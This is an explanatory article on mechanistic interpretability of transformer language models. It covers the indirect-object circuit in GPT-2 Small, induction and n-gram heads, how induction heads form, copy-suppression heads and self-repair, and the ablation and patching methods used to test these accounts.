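# How Rival Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks Have Been Unified under More General Mechanisms

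## What is a circuit explanation, and when do two of them compete?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the steps the network ends up carrying out, so researchers have to recover those steps from the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through it as it runs. The result is often a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. To give a circuit explanation of a behaviour is to identify such a subgraph and say what each part of it contributes to that behaviour.

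Most circuit explanations cover one behaviour in one model on a narrow set of inputs. Some have later turned out to be instances of a broader mechanism. Others have been replaced by a rival explanation or have turned out to involve several mechanisms.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

The language models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current chat assistants. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

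Researchers often study GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it twice, first the combined output of its attention heads and then the output of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits.

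Each component only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore estimate how much one head contributed to one word's logit, though a rescaling step before the unembedding makes the answer slightly inexact.

MLPs work on each position separately; they transform what is already there, and they often seem to retrieve stored facts. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. A head does this with two matrices that researchers can study apart. The first, W_QK, compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one. The second, W_OV, transforms the vectors that the head reads. If x(s) is the vector at position s, and A(t, s) is the weight that position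 t gives to position s, then

output at t = sum over s of A(t, s) · W_OV · x(s)

The QK circuit sets the weights A, and the OV circuit sets what a given amount of attention adds to the residual stream. "Circuit" here means one half of a head, which is an older and narrower use of the word. The division matters because two heads can have the same attention pattern but opposite effects. For example, one may copy the word it attends to and raise that word's logit, while the other writes the reverse and lowers it.

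### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

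A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
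| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
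| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The name movers illustrate the different roles of a head's OV and QK circuits. Their OV circuits copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector straight through one of these circuits and on to the logits, that name ranked in the top five in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The preference for "Mary" over "John" arises in the QK circuits, where the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to.

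### How researchers test such claims

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. Setting a head's output to zero is crude, because later components may depend on its usual level, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with an average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before now did most of the copying. These heads are called backup name movers. Half of the eight closely resemble the regular name movers, and the rest are a mixed group, including one that copies the wrong name, "John". A small drop after an ablation can therefore mean either that the component did little or that something downstream made up for its loss,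 which researchers now call self-repair.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A component's effect is the score in the normal run minus the score in the patched run. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sentences in which Mary and John had exchanged roles, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads (out of 144 heads in the model), and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Path patching, a finer variant, changes only what a component sends along one connection. Wang and colleagues found most of the circuit by applying path patching step by step, backwards from the logits.

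The third tool, the logit lens, involves no intervention. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and reads off the tokens with the highest logits. The writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In one example there, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice in a text. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top token only in the very last layers. Barez and colleagues point out that the middle layers may store information in a form that does not suit the unembedding, and that the model does not necessarily use a token that the lens can read.

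A good circuit should be both necessary (removing it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone). With every other head ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full logit difference. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 logits, so the circuit leaves out something that matters. It also contains no MLPs, and ablating every MLP after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Such gaps are fairly normal for the field. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

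### The heads that favoured the wrong answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the model worse at the task. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but have the opposite effect on the logits. Removing both from the circuit raised its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

Training pushes a model's weights towards better predictions, so two heads that reliably work against the right answer need explaining. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the damage from confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily, by lowering the model's confidence, but they did not test this. Their data suggested that the label "negative name mover" was too narrow, because the heads also lowered the logit of the correct next token on random tokens repeated in the same order. When the name movers were removed, the negative effect shrank, and that of head 10.7 turned positive, which suggests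 that it depended on what the earlier heads had written. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists 10.7 under its later name, the copy-suppression head.

### What makes two explanations rivals

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. They define two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They then trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR ("one or the other but not both"), so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms passed the causal tests perfectly. An explanation that passes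 the usual tests may therefore not be the only one that does.

Some disputes are about what a single component does. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Such heads were already known when Wang and colleagues found them in the IOI circuit. They do a different job there, because the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". Both descriptions can be true, and they compete only if one is meant to cover everything the head does.

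Other disputes are about the algorithm behind a behaviour. GPT-2 Small might find the indirect object by parsing the sentence for its subject, or by ruling out the name that appears twice. On ordinary IOI sentences, both methods give "Mary". Wang and colleagues separated them by adding a short sentence with a second "Mary", so that both names appeared twice but the grammar of the final clause stayed the same. The model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" in the same place instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. This is good evidence for duplicate detection, but the model still got most of the altered sentences right, and the circuit does not explain how.

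Two accounts may also differ only in their level of detail, in which case they may not compete. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 Small that suffices for IOI by its own measure, and found three of the four S-inhibition heads. No pair of heads scored above 0.466, and the threshold was 0.9. This does not refute the circuit of 26 heads, because that circuit lists every head that takes part, not the fewest that suffice.

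Finally, some disagreements come from the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran automated circuit discovery for IOI on GPT-2 Small under thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. Results also depend on the choice of sentences, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model some fifty times the size of GPT-2 Small. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.93 on such sentences and 0.63 on sentences with three. Two teams could therefore easily publish conflicting circuits when they differ only in method.

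### Absorbed, displaced or split

When a real conflict is resolved, one of three things can happen to a narrow account. A broader account absorbs it if it remains true as a special case. A rival replaces it if the component it credits turns out to contribute little to the behavior and something else is mainly responsible. This can easily happen when two components are active on the same inputs and the first study examined only one of them. The account splits if what looked like one mechanism turns out to be several.

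In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position, where there had seemed to be only one, roughly "avoid John". They separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences that altered only some of the information. With S_pos (position) and S_tok (name) set to 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, the logit difference was about 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok, so position has more than twice the effect of the name.

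A general explanation can absorb a narrower one in two ways, and each needs different evidence. In the first, the same component does the same thing on more inputs. Wang and colleagues tested for this using random tokens repeated in the same order. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to a duplicate, so their roles extend well beyond sentences about Mary and John. Head 0.10 failed the duplicate test. In ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token and looks back to an earlier copy when the token is a name, so the broader description does not cover it.

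The other way is to find a more abstract description that different components satisfy. The description fixes a role or a structure, and the parts that fill it may vary, even within one head. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), tracing work on IOI has shown a name mover carrying entirely different internal signals in different sentence templates while its role stayed the same. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared six models, including GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It searched each for a "core", a limited set of directions in the activations that carries the answer to the IOI task. Flipping the core inverted the answer in all six.

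Such a description leaves out differences between the models, and if it is loose enough, it will fit anything that gets the answer right. The six cores do not establish how much two circuits may differ and still count as one mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, removing the smallest core at the second mention of the subject alone reduced performance to about chance. The other five models kept much of their performance until the core at the end of the sentence was also removed.

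## What did induction heads explain, and how general was the claim?

Outside the IOI circuit, induction heads have the simpler role of continuing repeated text. In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that the same mechanism accounts for most of what language models learn from their prompts. If so, a two-head circuit would explain many behaviours that look unrelated.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

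In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token, C is a good guess for the next token because it followed B last time. The model has to make this guess at the second B. One head cannot do this alone because it needs to find a token that came after B, and the vector at C's position initially encodes only C and its place in the sequence, not the token before it.

An earlier head has to add that information. The QK circuit of the later head can then use it when it matches a query from the current position against a key from each position it can attend to. The two heads work as follows:

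1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies what it reads. The vector at C now also contains the information "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second B. Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C matches and the head attends to C.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies C to the current position and raises its logit.

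In K-composition, as in step 2, the output of one head feeds into the keys of a later one. GPT-2 also seems to get the same result through Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's query. The earlier head attends from the second B to the first and copies its position, and the induction head shifts the copied position forward by one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by what they do. They tested each model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that memorised phrases could not help. An induction head had to show both prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or of the last few tokens, and copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. Both kinds of wiring fit this definition, so "induction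 head" was already a general description of different circuits. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads showed prefix matching but lowered the logit of the token they attended to, much like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Olsson and colleagues did not explain these heads.

### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Many researchers measure it by giving a model a few worked examples of a task and checking its accuracy on a new one. Olsson and colleagues chose a broader measure based on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

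in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is the model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the extra context improves the model's predictions more. A gap of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th.

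"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit that induction heads rely on, showed none of these changes.

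Changes in individual predictions also fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs there. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues presented six lines of evidence and graded each one. The table shows their grades for the strong claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning. Some grades are higher for the weaker claim that the heads perform part of it.

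| Line of evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form shifts in-context learning | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
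| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should improve predictions | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models behave like small ones on these measures | – | – | Analogy |

The second line of evidence comes from a change to the architecture that let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. A single layer could then perform the function of the previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

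The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which suggest that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because in-context learning could also come from MLPs and heads working together. The large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots each to show what appeared when during training.

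Olsson and colleagues themselves raised another possible explanation for the timing. The window may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several products of that change, and the others could matter more in a large model, which has many more heads to combine.

The score itself is another weakness, because it was about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The large models had gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. A measure that barely distinguishes these models cannot establish that they learn from context in the same way. Later experiments also showed that the score can diverge from accuracy on tasks specified by examples.

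### From literal to fuzzy induction

Literal induction follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It can repeat a name, but most uses of a prompt involve no exact repetition. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* resemble A and B, respectively, in the model's internal representations. Literal copying is the special case where A\* is identical to A and B\* to B.

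The evidence came from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. Another head worked on an invented labelling task with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the label depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, where the model predicts the label, this head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category.

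On repeated random tokens, both heads also attended as induction heads should, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 for the translation head and 0.94 for the labelling head. A head that copied text literally scored 0.75. Their copying scores were less convincing, at 0.20 for the translation head and 0.69 for the labelling head, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process the translation head's output further.

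If the looser rule had held up, it would have unified separate accounts of how a model repeats a phrase, translates a sentence it has just seen in another language, and labels a new item by analogy with earlier ones. In all three cases, the model would find an earlier point in the context that resembles the current one and produce the counterpart of what came next. Statisticians would call this a nearest-neighbour method. To unify these accounts, the proposal relied both on the same heads working on more inputs and on different heads fitting a single, more abstract description.

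Olsson and colleagues presented the general claim as a conjecture. They had picked out a few striking heads and recorded where those heads attended and which logits they directly affected, but had not removed the heads to see whether translation or labelling got worse. They also could not trace the circuits behind the heads, because they had no good way to analyse MLPs. They could not tell whether the heads ran one general algorithm that reduces to copying on repeated text, or used separate mechanisms for literal copying and for matching meanings.

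A bigger problem, in my view of the evidence's logic, would be easy to miss: the rule does not define resemblance.

The network can treat "June grape" and "October cherry" as similar only after it has represented each as a month and a fruit. If earlier layers build those representations, most of the explanation lies in those layers, and the induction head performs only the easier step. Without an independent measure of similarity, almost any successful use of an earlier example would count as fuzzy induction.

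*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. The rest of the network formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. This suggests that ordinary models develop most of these heads for literal copying, although the count would miss any head that matches only by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate heads that copy whole words.

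### Longer prefixes and related words

Early extensions changed different parts of the original rule. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, changed how much of the context has to match. They trained transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages, so the model had to infer each language from its prompt. In one eight-layer model, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, and together they gave every position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens, so after A B C … A B it attended to C. Akyürek and colleagues called this an n-gram head, since an n-gram is a run of n tokens.

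The evidence for n-gram heads came from attention patterns, information decoded from the activations, and the similarity of the model's predictions to those of simple n-gram statistics. None of it came from removing the heads. Akyürek and colleagues also trained a 340-million-parameter transformer on ordinary text with such heads built in. The heads lowered its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by 6.7%. A gain of this size suggests that longer matches are useful and that ordinary training at this scale does not reliably produce heads that find them.

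*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that small models learn such strategies in stages. They first rely on how often each token occurs, then on what follows the last token, and then on what follows the last two.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, have since brought literal induction and n-gram matching under one formula. They proved that a two-layer transformer can compare the last k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier position s, and give that position a weight of

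weight(s) ∝ exp(β₁m₁ + … + βₖmₖ)

Here mᵣ is 1 if the r-th most recent token equals the token r places before s, and 0 otherwise. The β values set how much each match counts. The model gives each token a probability proportional to the total weight of the positions where it occurred. With k = 2 and both β values at 2, a position has a weight of about 55 if both tokens match, about 7.4 if one matches, and 1 if neither does. As the β values grow, the weight concentrates on full matches, and the model approaches an exact n-gram head, or literal induction if k = 1.

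Trained transformers showed the attention patterns that this construction predicts. The account thus includes the two narrower ones as limiting cases, and it defines a partial match precisely. But the data were Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last few tokens. A match can be partial here because some tokens differ, but not because different tokens have similar meanings. The account therefore does not explain the translation and labelling heads.

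Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, loosened the copying step instead. In the language model InternLM2-1.8B, they looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word, such as the object of a verb or the whole to which a part belongs. For subjects and objects, the best heads scored close to 0.3 on their index of this effect, compared with less than 0.1 for a control without such a relation. The name "semantic induction head" is a little misleading, because a head can qualify without prefix matching, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token.

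Ren and colleagues also objected that the loss-based score does not cover learning from worked examples. They trained another model from scratch and tracked three abilities. Later tokens became easier to predict as soon as training began. The model began to answer in the right format after about 1.6 billion tokens, and to give the right labels after about 4 billion. Some semantic induction heads strengthened at this last stage, while the copying scores of some other heads fell. Like Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models, this evidence rests on timing alone.

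### How induction heads form

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically why training produces the literal mechanism. Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs. Its input was N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and it had to output that item's label.

The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors that encode the items. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move them in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average training update must also be unchanged by the rotation. This symmetry rules out almost every change to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay within these 19 dimensions throughout training.

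In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. They correspond to the steps of an induction head: the first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three alone, the induction head formed slightly faster.

The three steps form in reverse order. The output step forms first because even an average over the whole context contains some information about the right answer. The matching step can then improve on that average, and once it works, the previous-token step forms quickly. The total time grows with N², where N is the number of pairs, so doubling N roughly quadruples it.

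This explains how ordinary training can assemble a circuit whose parts are of little use alone, but we learn much less from it about how general the circuit is. The figure of 19 is specific to this task and simplified architecture, and the proof of the quadratic time assumes that only the three parameters can change. The proof also assumes that all item vectors are at right angles to each other, so no item resembles another. Without such resemblance, the result cannot show whether fuzzy matching would form alongside literal matching.

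Evidence from language models supports the idea that induction heads are prepared gradually. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than clustered around the sudden change. The heads continued to develop even when 95% of the samples in the critical window were masked.

The literal mechanism also recurs widely, but its timing and its position in the network can vary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined previous-token attention in nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. This attention pattern emerged at around 2 billion tokens in nearly all the runs, but the positions of the heads varied more. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports a similar contrast for induction heads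 themselves. In three runs of a baseline model, they formed at 12 different positions, none common to all three runs. In three runs that began with weights already trained on English, they formed at only four positions, three of which were common to all three runs. The timing also differs between transformers, since the baseline formed its induction heads after some 15 to 30 million words, about a hundredth of the amount used before they formed in Olsson and colleagues' models.

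## Why did heads that favour wrong answers turn out to be doing one job?

Work on the IOI circuit and on induction heads left some odd behaviour unexplained. In GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name and then lower its logit. To check how consistently they do this, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the two heads' OV circuits. The input name then ranked among the top five output tokens in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues had seen heads that find a repeated sequence as induction heads do, but lower the logit of the token that would continue it. Later work calls these anti-induction heads.

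It was also unclear why other heads take over when the name movers are missing, an example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced both kinds of negative head, and part of self-repair, to a single rule. They define a negative head as one that mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, whereas earlier work had used one artificial task at a time.

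### Copy suppression in three steps

A head performs copy suppression when it lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the context. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Components in earlier layers copy a word from the text and predict "love" again.
2. At "and", head 10.7 forms its query from a residual stream that now contains this prediction. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
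3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", and "war" comes out ahead.

The same thing happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where earlier layers favour another "Adobe" and the right word is "passwords". The rule doesn't depend on names, grammar or repeated sequences, or on whether the copied token is right. When it is right, as "Mary" is in the IOI task, the head makes the prediction worse. On web text, head 10.7 reduced the loss on average, but it did harm on almost as many tokens as it helped. Frequent harm is not unusual, since most heads in the last three layers directly harm more than a quarter of predictions.

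### How well the rule describes head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues began with the head's weights, which they could examine without choosing any sentences. To test the OV circuit, they supposed that the head attends to a single token, and calculated what it would then add to every logit:

effect on logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E is the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and W_U is the unembedding. The calculation includes the first MLP because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to get a token's identity mainly from that MLP's output. For 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The result largely held in real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

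For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a residual stream that predicts only that token. They compared this query with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself, so when the model predicts "love", the head should attend to "love".

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so a simpler explanation might be that the head just matches similar tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a query that represented the token as present in the text rather than as predicted. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

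They also looked at the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions:

- By the logit lens, a token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

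### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

None of these tests measures how much of the head's behaviour the rule explains. To find out, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in the head except copy suppression and checked how much the model's predictions changed. They restricted the head's output so that attention to a token could only lower that token's own logit. They restricted its attention by keeping only what the head read from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replacing the rest with an average.

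They measured the change with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The score compares the restricted head with a head whose whole direct effect on the logits they had replaced by its average:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

Each D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. If removing the head moved the predictions by 0.100 and restricting it moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%. The score leaves out the head's effects through later components, but these contribute little to its usefulness. Removing the direct path raised the average loss by about 0.010 nats, while removing all the indirect paths raised it by less than 0.002.

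The percentage depends heavily on what the ablation keeps and on how one measures the change:

| What remains of head 10.7 | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output, normal attention | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Restricted attention, normal output | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average size of the change, up or down | 45% |
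| Attention recalculated from the predicted token's direction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% is a reason for caution. Gains and losses on different tokens cancel out in an average, so the rule describes the head's overall usefulness better than its effect on each prediction. Part of the 76.9% also reflects a lenient test, because the same ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, which nobody thinks are copy suppressors. Still, head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, and its score rose to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most.

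Some of the remainder is a looser kind of copy suppression. In 42% of the cases in real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a family of related tokens. Unlike the proposal for fuzzy induction, theirs includes rules for what counts as related, covering capital letters, plurals, shared roots and the like. But they wrote the rules after looking at these same cases, so the 90% figure would need to be checked on new text.

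### Negative name movers and anti-induction heads as one case

In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence. Head 10.7 detects the prediction, attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer. This explains why Wang and colleagues saw the negative effect shrink when they removed the name movers. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the dependence by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about unrelated people. Head 10.7 had attended much more to "Mary" than to "John", but after the replacement its attention to the two names differed by only 0.08. For head 11.10, the difference was 0.0006.

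Anti-induction works the same way. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, induction heads predict the token that came next the first time. A copy-suppression head then finds this token in the context and lowers its logit. The induction heads search for the matching prefix and the copy-suppression head only uses their result, although it can look as if it did the search itself.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from many models by how much they suppressed the right name in IOI and the right token in repeated random sequences. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both. This is good evidence that the negative effect is not specific to either task, but it is a correlation among heads chosen for being negative on both. Removing the induction heads to see whether anti-induction disappears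 would be a more direct test. The published version, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), also compared anti-induction with copy suppression on web text and found some heads that did only one of the two. The broader rule therefore replaces the narrow accounts for head 10.7, but not for every negative head.

### Self-repair by copy suppression and by backup heads

Copy suppression leads to self-repair almost automatically. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", there is nothing to suppress, and the negative heads stop lowering its logit. A head whose contribution to the logit difference rises from −1.5 to −0.5 offsets one unit of the loss, even though it never favours the right answer.

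McDougall and colleagues measured each component's share of the repair as

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / sum over i of (y_i − x_i)

where x is a component's contribution before the name movers are gone, y is its contribution afterwards, and the sum covers every component downstream of them. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. They also cover for each other. Without head 10.7, the copied token is still a strong prediction when the residual stream reaches head 11.10, which then suppresses it more.

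The backup name movers need a different explanation, because their responses are the reverse of the negative heads' at both stages:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Both types make "Mary" more likely when the name movers are missing, one by suppressing the name less and the other by copying it more. They also seem to respond to different signals. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the direction that encodes the prediction "Mary" from the backup heads' input, most of them behaved much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must hold them back, and nobody has identified it.

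### More ways a model can make up for a missing head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved the question from IOI to general text. They removed single heads from models of several families and defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. On average, this repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. The effect also appeared in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

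Some of the repair comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A head that supports the model's prediction usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so the stream gets shorter without it. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows:

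change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. This part of self-repair is a by-product of the ablation, so it is not evidence that training prepared the model for damage.

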